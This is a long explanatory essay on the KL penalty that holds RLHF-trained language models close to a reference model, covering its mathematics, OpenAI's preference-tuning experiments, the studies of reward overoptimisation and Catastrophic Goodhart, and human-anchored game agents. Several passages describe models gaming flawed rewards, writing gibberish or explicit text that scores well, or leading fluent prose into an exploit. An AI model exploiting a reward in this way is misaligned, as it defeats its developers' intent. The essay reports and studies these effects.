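# The Pretrained Model's Likelihood as a Value Anchor or a Liability

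## What a pretrained model's likelihood is and how training uses it

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers usually train it first to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, then train it further, often on rewards, to follow instructions, give answers people like or do arithmetic correctly. In the later phase, many developers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's writing drifts from what an earlier version would have written. In effect, the penalty protects the earlier version's probabilities, which reflect grammar, common knowledge and social conventions, as well as the prejudices and bad habits of the people who wrote the text. Researchers disagree about how much of this the penalty preserves and whether preserving it is the penalty's purpose.

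### Likelihood and log-probability

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary being next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, over the whole collection of training text, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A continuation gets a high probability when writing like it often followed similar text in the training data, and the procedure does not score it for truth or kindness.

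The likelihood of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities. If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their joint likelihood is 0.01. Such products shrink quickly (a hundred tokens at 0.5 each come to less than one in 10³⁰), so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In nats, the unit for natural logarithms, the three-token text has a log-probability of about −4.6 and the hundred-token text about −69. A difference of 2.3 nats is a factor of ten in probability. Because longer texts nearly always score lower, a log-probability is hard to interpret by itself, and it is more useful to compare two models' log-probabilities for the same text.

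High likelihood does not guarantee quality. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A good model should be able to recognise the misconception, but it should not present it as true in half of its answers about it. Likewise, a coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes but still write like the rare skilled programmer in its training data.

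### Which model is the reference

A base model has only been pretrained. It continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur on web pages. A supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model is a base model trained further on example answers. An aligned model has also been trained to be helpful and avoid harm. Any of these can serve as the reference model, which is the frozen copy whose likelihood the penalty uses.

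Much confusion comes from calling all of these models "the base". Rafailov and colleagues use "base reference policy" to mean the initial SFT model ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for whatever chooses the actions, here the language model). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the reference simply as a pretrained model. Lambert writes in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model and sometimes a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. When developers have a public set of comparisons but no access to the SFT model that produced the answers, Rafailov and colleagues recommend training a substitute reference on the preferred answers alone.

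The choice of reference model determines which behaviour the penalty preserves. If the reference is a base model, the penalty pulls the trained model towards the statistics of the pretraining data. If it is an SFT model, the penalty also pulls towards the example answers, including their tone and format, and towards whatever fine-tuning on them left unchanged from pretraining. Evidence about one kind of reference model therefore may not apply to another.

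### The objective and its solution

Let p be the model in training and q the reference model, and let r(y) be the reward for an answer y. The prompt stays fixed, so the formulas leave it out. Training looks for the p that maximises

average reward of answers from p − β · KL(p ‖ q)

where KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trained model to the reference model, is

the average, over answers y from p, of log p(y) − log q(y).

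The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of divergence. The penalty is simple to compute. As Lambert describes it, the trained model generates an answer, both models assign log-probabilities to its tokens, and the difference between the two sums is the estimate of the divergence.

Korbak and colleagues point out that one can fold the penalty into the reward. Each answer then earns

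r(y) + β log q(y) − β log p(y).

The last term is a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. The middle term, the one at issue here, rewards the trained model for writing text that has a high likelihood under the reference model. This reward is in the same units as the reward for human approval or a correct result.

The objective has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra reach it. First write out the average as a sum over all possible answers:

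Σ p(y) · [ r(y) − β log( p(y) / q(y) ) ].

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

Σ p(y) · [ log( p(y) / q(y) ) − r(y)/β ].

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the bracket collapses into a single logarithm:

Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / [ q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] ).

The expression in square brackets is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to 1. Call its total Z, and let t(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Substituting t gives

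KL(p ‖ t) − log Z.

Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when its two distributions agree. The best possible trained model is therefore t itself:

t(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10*. With a large β, it stays close to the reference model, and as β shrinks, probability concentrates on the highest-reward answers.

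Dividing the formula for one answer, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z and gives a more telling version:

t(a) / t(b) = [ q(a) / q(b) ] · exp( [ r(a) − r(b) ] / β ).

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This applies to a choice between two wordings, and also to a choice between a fair and a prejudiced description of someone if both earn the same reward. The formula also shows that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward.

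These are properties of the optimum. Training moves a model toward them but stops short of the optimum, so a particular model may not have them.

### Gibberish against a sensible answer

Suppose a string of gibberish has a reference probability of 0.000001 but earns a reward of 10 because of a flaw in the scoring. A sensible answer has a reference probability of 0.1 and earns a reward of 1. Before rescaling, the weight of each is its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

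| β | Weight of gibberish | Weight of sensible answer | Gibberish as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00015 | 0.16 | 0.09% |
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.27 | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 485 | 0.74 | 99.8% |

At β = 1 the sensible answer is more likely than the gibberish, and at β = 0.5 the gibberish is far more likely. The sensible answer is 100,000 times as likely under the reference model, a difference of 11.5 nats, and the gibberish has a reward advantage of 9, so the two are equally likely at β = 9/11.5, or about 0.78. Even with the penalty at β = 1, the gibberish's probability rises from one in 100,000 to about one in thirteen.

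The exponential makes the outcome very sensitive to the size of the scoring error. If the flawed reward were 100,000 instead of 10, β would have to be about 8,700 to keep the sensible answer more probable, and ordinary differences in reward would then have almost no effect on the model. A penalty of this form protects well against moderate errors on improbable text, poorly against enormous ones, and not at all against errors on text to which the reference model already assigns high probability. Experiments on overoptimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls, test how large the errors are in practice.

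### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two models affects which changes are penalized heavily. Suppose training moves half of the model's probability onto the gibberish string and halves the probability of everything else. KL(p ‖ q), the direction used in the objective, is then about 6.2 nats, while KL(q ‖ p) is only about 0.7. KL(p ‖ q) is much larger because it averages over what the trained model writes. Half of those samples are the gibberish string, and each one contributes the log of the ratio between 0.5 and 0.000001. KL(q ‖ p) averages over what the reference model writes, where the gibberish almost never appears.

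Now suppose instead that the trained model stops producing half of what the reference model would write and doubles the probability of the rest. KL(p ‖ q) is then about 0.7 nats, while KL(q ‖ p) is infinite because the reference model still writes texts that the trained model never does. The commonly used penalty, KL(p ‖ q) or reverse KL, is therefore large for new kinds of text and small for omissions. Losing half of the reference model's range reduces the reward by about 0.7β.

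As Lambert shows, minimising the loss in supervised fine-tuning is the same as minimising the forward KL divergence, from the example data to the model, which forces the model to put some probability on everything in the data. In the experiments that Lambert reviews, models trained on their own samples forgot less than models trained on fixed examples, as in supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that the KL divergence between the initial and trained models, measured only on text from the new task, accounted for nearly all the variation in how much the models forgot of their old abilities (R² = 0.96). This is good evidence that staying close to the initial model in KL preserves abilities, but it doesn't show what happens to values.

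### RLHF, DPO and RLVR

The methods that use this objective differ mainly in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Rafailov and colleagues summarise it, an SFT model writes pairs of answers and people mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score such that the difference between two scores predicts the human choice:

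probability that people prefer a to b = 1 / (1 + exp( −[ r(a) − r(b) ] )).

When one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. The gibberish in the example scores 9 points higher than the sensible answer, so the reward model predicts that people would choose it in more than 99.9% of comparisons. The prediction is absurd, but a reward model can easily make it, because its training pairs came from an SFT model that hardly ever writes such strings. The last step of RLHF is reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores, with the KL penalty.

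Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the solution above to express the reward as r(y) = β log( t(y)/q(y) ) + β log Z. The human choice depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the Z term, which nobody can compute in practice, cancels. This leaves a prediction of human preferences that depends only on the two language models. Training adjusts p so that, for each pair, the ratio p/q is higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. The reference model's likelihood is part of the loss, and there is no separate penalty term to remove. In their experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or improved on the quality of RLHF in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. However, the loss constrains only relative likelihoods, and Lambert describes a variant that adds a term to keep the preferred answer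 likely in absolute terms.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check that a program can run, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, kept the rest of the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty to a reference model. Many later recipes for reasoning models dropped the penalty.

### A prior or a brake

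Everyone in this discussion accepts the algebra. What people dispute is why the reference model should be in the formula.

According to Korbak and colleagues, a model that maximises reward alone should give all its probability to the single highest-scoring text. They call this distribution collapse and argue that it is a separate problem from faulty rewards, since even a reward function that captured human preferences perfectly would cause it. Researchers had already seen milder forms in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, where training on reward made the output more repetitive and less fluent.

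In their account, the penalty turns training into Bayesian inference, which updates a prior belief in light of evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the solution t is the posterior. In an example from their appendix, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. The solution is then the reference model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive. Texts that are equally likely to be inoffensive keep their relative probabilities.

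The paper also argues from practice that reward maximisation degenerates without any control on divergence, whereas generative distributional control, which minimises a divergence and is not reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of the penalised objective. It infers that closeness to a target distribution, rather than reward maximisation, explains the success of RLHF. This inference is reasonable for fluency and diversity, but it does not establish that the prior is good. The paper itself lists offensiveness, social bias and dishonesty among the things language models pick up from their training data, and a Bayesian who starts from a poor prior needs strong evidence to move away from it. The paper also concedes that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on settings such as β.

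A commenter on the forum version of the paper broadly agreed with its perspective but placed less value on the reference model. The commenter argued that an ideal system gives the answer that looks best given what it knows, and that random variation between answers has no value in itself. In this view, developers who want ten different drafts should reward difference directly, and matching web text is a temporary shortcut. The commenter valued the penalty because it keeps the model exploring and makes it change slowly enough for the reward model to remain accurate. Rafailov and colleagues also write that the penalty keeps the model near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate, but in the same sentence they credit it with maintaining diversity.

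Korbak replied with a supposition, not backed by an experiment, that web text might be "already approximately aligned with human preferences". If so, alignment would consist of learning the distribution of human writing and then learning how to adjust it. The second step would be easier than teaching good behaviour from scratch, because the reward model would have to be right only about text that resembles human writing. He added that a Bayesian should not trust a reward model blindly. Later in the thread he allowed that the value of staying close to the original distribution might depend on what one wants a language model to be. Closeness might be only a means for a decision-maker that happens to have learned from text, but worth having for its own sake in something more like an oracle, a store of knowledge and common sense.

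Much also depends on how far rewards can improve. Another commenter expected that people would never be able to give reliable feedback on whether a model tells the truth about complex matters, which would make closeness to existing text a lasting safeguard. Someone who expects feedback to get much better will regard the penalty as temporary. Whether the penalty is a brake or a prior also affects how developers should use it. If it is a brake, the right reference is whichever model wrote the answers that people compared, and developers can drop the penalty once the reward is hard to exploit. If it is a prior, they should choose a reference whose conduct they want to keep, and they lose something by dropping the penalty even when the reward is perfect.

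Both readings assume that likelihood preserves something that matters. In an answer to the forum question *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, one writer doubts that it preserves much. The writer's intuition is that the KL penalty works sentence by sentence, so it prevents gibberish, but a model can still exploit flaws in its reward by writing beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to the exploit. The writer reports no measurements, but the arithmetic of log-probabilities makes the idea plausible. Fifty tokens of gibberish, each with a reference probability of 1 in 20,000, add about 495 nats to the KL divergence if the model always writes them. A fluent answer that takes a bad turn at one token, where the reference model gave that turn a chance of 1 in 1,000, adds about 7 nats, and the rest of the answer adds almost nothing if the reference model would have continued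 in a similar way.

A penalty on unlikely text could therefore keep a model's prose human while the reward shapes its conduct. It could also preserve human conventions of conduct, if the reference model gives them enough probability. Or it could entrench the biases and harmful tendencies of the pretraining data wherever the reward doesn't penalize them. The outcome depends on the reference model, the reward and the size of β.

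## OpenAI's early preference-tuning experiments

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI ran the experiments that gave RLHF its usual form. They took the KL penalty from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to train models that write music and dialogue. OpenAI's reasons for keeping the penalty changed over those years, and the experiments show fairly clearly what it preserved.

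### Happy stories and copied summaries

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. Two involved continuing a passage from a book, one in a happy tone and the other with vivid physical description. The other two involved summarising news articles and Reddit posts. Paid labellers picked the best of four outputs, and the team fitted a reward model to their choices. The reference model was ordinary pretrained GPT-2 for the summaries and GPT-2 with further next-token training on books for the stories. Both were close to base models, since neither had been trained on example answers.

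The team said the penalty encouraged varied output and kept the text within the range where the reward model was accurate. In the story tasks, the penalty was also part of the task's definition, because labellers judged only the style and the team relied on the reference model's likelihood, through the penalty, to keep the story coherent and on topic.

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the team therefore chose a target divergence and let β adjust. At each step a controller computed

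e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1e. A model 50% beyond its target would hit the limit, and β would rise by 2%. The targets were 10 nats for happy stories and 6 for descriptive ones. To see how much freedom that is, suppose a model writes only one kind of text, which makes up a share s of the reference model's output, and keeps the relative probabilities within it. Its KL divergence is log(1/s). Ten nats are enough to write nothing but a kind of text that the reference model produces once in 22,000 attempts, and six nats are enough for one in 400.

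To test training without the penalty, the team used a classifier trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews as an artificial reward. The model soon responded to unrelated passages with strings such as "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding a bonus for varied output, the −β log p(y) part of the objective, without a reference model produced different gibberish with the same score. Keeping the output in English therefore also required the β log q(y) part.

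After training with the penalty on only 5,000 human comparisons, the model wrote happy continuations that labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time. The models trained to summarise copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, yet labellers preferred their summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases. The team suspected that some labellers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy. The penalty did little to prevent copying, because copied sentences are fluent and the original GPT-2 already copied occasionally. Copying did improve accuracy, as the team judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the trained model accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original model.

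### The sign-flip accident

While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. They write that a reversed reward normally leads to incoherent output, but in this case the bug reversed the KL penalty as well. They do not print the faulty formula. Flipping the whole objective would have rewarded divergence, and flipping the penalty again would have turned it back into a cost. The result they describe fits a model trained to maximise

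average of −r(y) for answers from p − β · KL(p ‖ q).

In other words, training sought the lowest-rated text while still holding the model close to natural language.

The labellers' instructions determined which text that was. They were to choose the most positive and happy continuation, but to treat anything sexually explicit or otherwise offensive as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive. The reward model therefore gave explicit text its lowest scores, and the language model quickly learned to write only that, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers something like the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota assembly line.

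In their words, the output was "not gibberish but maximally bad". The solution from the previous section explains how both halves of that description can hold. With the reward reversed, it becomes

t(y) = q(y) · exp(−r(y)/β) / Z.

The reference probability q(y) still keeps the text fluent, but the reward now favours what the labellers rejected. q(y) does not prevent this as long as the reference model sometimes writes such text. If the run had the usual 10-nat target for happy stories, the tuned model could have written only explicit continuations within that target, provided the reference model wrote one in every 22,000.

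This was a single accident, and the team published neither samples nor a measured divergence. It shows that a penalty can preserve a model's fluency while its conduct becomes the opposite of what its developers wanted, but not that a reference model can never prevent such a change. If the reference model had written explicit text only once in a billion continuations, writing nothing else would have required a divergence of about 21 nats, twice the budget. The protection depends on how rare the bad behaviour is in the reference model, and this behaviour was evidently not rare enough in a model trained on web pages and books.

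### Summaries trained too far

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, again summarized Reddit posts, using models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and better-trained labellers. Their reference was an SFT model trained on summaries people had written of their own posts. They still used the penalty to encourage variety and to keep the output close to what the reward model had been trained on, but they no longer needed it to define coherence because labellers now judged the whole summary.

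To learn how far they could trust a reward model, OpenAI's researchers trained several models against an early version of it, varying β, the weight on the KL penalty. They then asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Small changes in β greatly affected the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. In one series of 1.3-billion-parameter models, the divergence was 3.8 nats at a β of 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07 and 19 at 0.05.

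The published examples of overtraining come from a model about 250 nats from the reference model. For a summary of at most 48 tokens, that averages more than 5 nats per token, so a typical token was well over a hundred times as likely under the trained model as under the reference. The trained model summarized a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics as a complaint about "negatively effecting long term fitness progress both personally and academically thoght wise". Most of the other samples repeat the same odd phrases and misspellings and end by begging for help. The penalty was too weak to preserve the prose, though Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

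### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

OpenAI then moved from summaries to general instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described InstructGPT, a set of models built from GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters. The KL penalty used an SFT model as its reference, and its stated purpose was to limit overoptimisation of the reward model.

Labellers liked the models' outputs, but the models got worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, a loss the team called an "alignment tax". The team tried to reduce it by strengthening the KL penalty on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with pretrained GPT-3 as the reference. Even at β = 2.0, a hundred times the normal value, the model did not fully recover on the two reading-comprehension tests they used, and its reward fell sharply. Using the SFT model as the reference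 gave similar results.

What worked better was to keep training on pretraining text during reinforcement learning. The new objective was

average of [ r(y) − β log( p(y)/q(y) ) ] + γ · average of log p(x),

where y is an answer from the model in training and x is a passage of the original pretraining text. They used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8. This reversed the losses on the two tests at little cost in reward, though the largest model still trailed GPT-3 on some tasks.

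The difference probably arises because the two terms are computed on different text. The penalty measures divergence on the model's answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve abilities that are worth keeping but that those prompts seldom use. The added term works like a forward KL penalty on the pretraining text itself, so the loss increases directly if the model starts giving some of that text much less probability.

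The researchers also warned that mixing in pretraining text might make undesirable behaviour more likely if the text contains it, and suggested filtering out toxic material. Their tests do not isolate this effect, but they show how much of GPT-3's behaviour survived. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of social stereotypes. It was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful language, and more toxic when the prompt asked for toxic language. Most versions were more truthful than GPT-3, but the smallest model trained with the mix was slightly less truthful than GPT-3 at the same size.

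### A "gold" reward model

Measuring overoptimisation with human labellers is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model instead. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised an SFT model against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

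They did this by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the SFT model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the optimised model to the SFT model. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed these curves:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and proxies (this b is unrelated to the penalty's β). Roughly, a measures how quickly the answers improve and b how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The formulas put the peak improvement at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The improvement falls back to zero at 4 times the peak's KL for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the team could optimize against them further. The team chose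 the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. When the team added one and varied its strength, the gold score still depended only on the model's KL divergence from the SFT model. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping the run early. At any given divergence, the penalised runs scored higher on the proxy but no higher on the gold model. The exact solution to the penalised objective helps explain the higher proxy scores, because it has the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence.

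This suggests that the penalty acts as a brake on training. If closeness to the reference model had steered training towards better answers, penalised models should have earned a higher gold score at the same distance from it. However, Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings, and their reinforcement-learning algorithm already limits how fast a model changes. Every run also started from the SFT model, so even the unpenalised models inherited its language and behaviour. Finally, the gold model is only a stand-in for people, and the experiment cannot detect its errors.

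Later work found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Rafailov and others that found the inverted U in direct methods, the family that includes DPO. The reference model in DPO's loss evidently does not prevent overoptimisation by itself.

### Rare answers with enormous rewards

These experiments all measured typical errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what a KL penalty can guarantee when errors are occasionally enormous. The answer depends on the tail of the reward distribution, which describes how quickly high rewards become rare among the reference model's answers. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

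If the chance that the pretrained model's answer earns a reward above x is 1/x², one answer in 10¹² earns more than a million. If training raises that rate to one in 10,000 and otherwise leaves the model's behavior unchanged, the average reward rises by at least about 100, while the KL divergence from the pretrained model is less than 0.002 nats. If the chance of a reward above x were e^(−x) instead, a light tail, raising the rate to one in 10,000 would produce a KL divergence of about 100 nats.

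Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. When the heavy tail comes from errors and true quality is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the reference model. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without bound as the KL penalty is loosened.

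"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, and the light-tail condition appears to hold for both. Scores for ordinary chatbot text looked roughly normal, which is light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. The paper also reports a search for strings that the larger model overrated. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This makes the failure unlikely for reward models like these, and a reward with a fixed maximum rules it out. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, and training might not find one. But the paper expresses doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and it concludes that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF works.

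### Is likely text good text?

Using likelihood to preserve quality assumes that more likely text is better, at least up to a point. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that searching for the most probable continuation is the wrong way to generate open-ended text, and that sampling from the whole distribution lets in an unreliable tail of improbable tokens. They proposed nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the small set that holds most of the probability. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) explained why cutting off the tail works by proving that discarding tokens below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has some probability in real language.

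Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, directly measured the relation between likelihood and human quality ratings. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations that covered a wide range of likelihoods. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. They call this the "likelihood trap". For one prompt about a company's phone menu, a continuation at −229 was nonsense, one at −86 was reasonable and one at −23 mostly repeated the prompt. The turning point is specific to this model and length of text, but the fall in ratings beyond it is a problem for anyone who wants to use likelihood as a quality score.

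The KL penalty mostly avoids the trap because it does not reward likelihood alone. When all rewards are equal, the optimum is the reference model itself, which still produces less likely sentences. Less than 0.5% of the samples that Zhang and colleagues drew from their model fell beyond the turning point. If a naturalness penalty instead rewarded log q(y) without subtracting log p(y), the optimum with no other reward would be the single most likely text, which in these experiments would probably be repetitive.

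Even between those extremes, likelihood predicts human preference poorly once the text is fluent. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on summaries from their preference-trained models, the SFT model's log-probability agreed with labellers at most 50% of the time, no better than chance. Their reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time. Using a larger SFT model did not reliably improve agreement. On news summaries written by an SFT model, log-probability tended to favour shorter summaries and those that copied more from the article.

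## Game agents held close to human play

In some activities, doing well depends largely on doing what people expect. This is less true of summarization, where how typical a summary is barely predicts whether readers will like it. But even a skilled driver is in danger on the wrong side of the road, and only local custom determines which side is wrong. Researchers who build agents for games and traffic have used a KL penalty to preserve such customs, keeping the agent close to a model of human behaviour. Their results are the strongest evidence that anchoring can preserve human norms.

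### Diplomacy and its conventions

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players on a map of Europe. Of its 75 provinces, 34 contain supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of these wins. Each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move, carry another unit across water or support a neighbouring unit, including another player's. Only one player can win outright, but players rarely get far without help from others. In the "no-press" version the players may not talk, so they propose alliances through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit.

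Programs have mastered chess and Go through self-play, in which copies of a program play each other and learn from the results. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this works in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because self-play can in principle find a strategy that does not lose on average to anyone. That guarantee disappears when a game involves cooperation, because many conventions may work but people use only a few of them. They give the example of agents that develop their own language, which would almost certainly not be English.

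DORA, an earlier agent that learned Diplomacy by self-play without human games, had this problem. It was superhuman in a two-player version and did well among copies of itself, but did badly among humanlike players. Three expert players reviewed some of its games without knowing which agent they were judging. One wrote that it had "a habit of annoying many players", and another complained that it had attacked Italy when Italy was its only ally.

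### How piKL works

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, a method for choosing each move in a game.

1. Before any play, the researchers train a network to predict moves in human games. This is the anchor policy, τ. It gives a probability to each action, meaning a complete set of orders for one player's units.
2. On each turn, the program draws up to 30 likely actions for every player from the anchor policy. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates how well each player will do after any combination of them.
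3. The program assigns each player a utility, where π is the player's policy for the turn:

   expected reward of π − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

4. The program simulates the turn many times. After each round it updates Q(a), the average reward that action a would have earned against the other players' choices so far, and moves each policy towards

   π(a) proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

5. It plays an action drawn from the average of its policies over all the rounds.

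The formula in step 4 is the reward-tilted reference again, with λ in place of β. Suppose that people choose a customary action 120 times as often as an unusual one, and that scores run from 0 to 1. The program is equally likely to choose either action when the unusual one's expected score is higher by λ · log 120. With λ as large as 0.1, that gap is 0.48, more than a single turn is likely to be worth, so the program imitates people unless an alternative is far better. With λ as small as 0.001, the gap is about 0.005, so custom matters mainly when the scores are close.

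Jacob and colleagues measured how often each program's most probable order matched the human one in 226 games held out from training. They also had each program play 700 games against six copies of the anchor policy. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders as well as the anchor did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a lighter penalty, λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. DORA matched only 29.1% of human orders. A related agent, which started from an imitation of human play and then trained by self-play without an anchor, matched 37.8%, so starting from human play was not enough to keep the agent close to it.

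In chess and Go, the standard search method already acts roughly like a penalty on KL divergence from the policy it starts from. When Jacob and colleagues started it from a policy trained to imitate people, it predicted human moves better than that policy did alone. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for the strongest group of chess players they modelled, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. This may be because strong players also look ahead, so searching for better moves can bring a program closer to how they play. In Diplomacy, predictions were not clearly better than those from imitation alone.

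### Different λ for different players

With a single λ, piKL models every player as equally attached to customary play. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single value with a probability distribution in distributional lambda piKL (DiL-piKL), which draws a new λ for each player in every simulated round. Each value can be read as a type of player, with a higher λ meaning more reliance on habit and less on calculation. Since a player's type is unknown, the agent prepares for a mixture. The mixture also leaves more probability for surprising moves than a single λ would, which may make the forecasts more robust.

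After the first turn, the agent models the players with λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1 and chooses its own action with 0.0001, the bottom of that range. On the first turn it uses 0.01 instead, to get varied, humanlike openings. Much of the human influence therefore comes from its forecast of what the other players will do. Supporting an ally scores well mainly because the agent predicts that the ally will respond as people do. The penalty on the agent's own choice adds only a little.

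Bakhtin and colleagues also used DiL-piKL in self-play, with the human anchor fixed throughout, to train an agent named Diplodocus. They entered two versions of Diplodocus and two comparison agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had seven anonymous players, one agent and six people, so an equal share of the score would be 14.3%.

| Agent | How it trained | Average score with people | Average score among AI agents |
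|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchored self-play, λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% ± 4 | 28% ± 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchored self-play, λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% ± 4 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot | Against imitations of people, no penalty on its own play | 23% ± 4 | 18% ± 1 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% ± 3 | 13% ± 1 |

Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first and Diplodocus-Low third in a rating that accounts for opponents' strength. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that either version beats the best people, or even BRBot. Training against imitations of people, with no anchor on its own play, raised BRBot's score most of the way from DORA's to Diplodocus's. However, the three experts found BRBot clumsy at cooperating, and all of them said they would most like to work with a version of Diplodocus, though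 they disagreed on which. One rated Diplodocus-Low "very weak".

### Card players and drivers

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They can give only a limited number of hints, so a good partner has to understand what a hint conventionally means. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) anchored an agent to a policy learned from about 240,000 games on one website. They paired it with 56 people of varied skill who had never played with it. The pairs averaged 17.18 points out of 25, compared with 14.54 when the same people played with human experts. An agent with no anchor, trained to play with a model that imitated people, did about as well, at 16.73. In a longer series with expert partners, the anchored agent scored 22.23 and the unanchored agent 21.21, a difference that could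 be due to chance (p = 0.097).

Experts still scored higher with each other (23.14) than with the anchored agent (19.29). Hu and colleagues suggest that experts share a few well-known sets of conventions and mostly play on sites other than the one that supplied the data.

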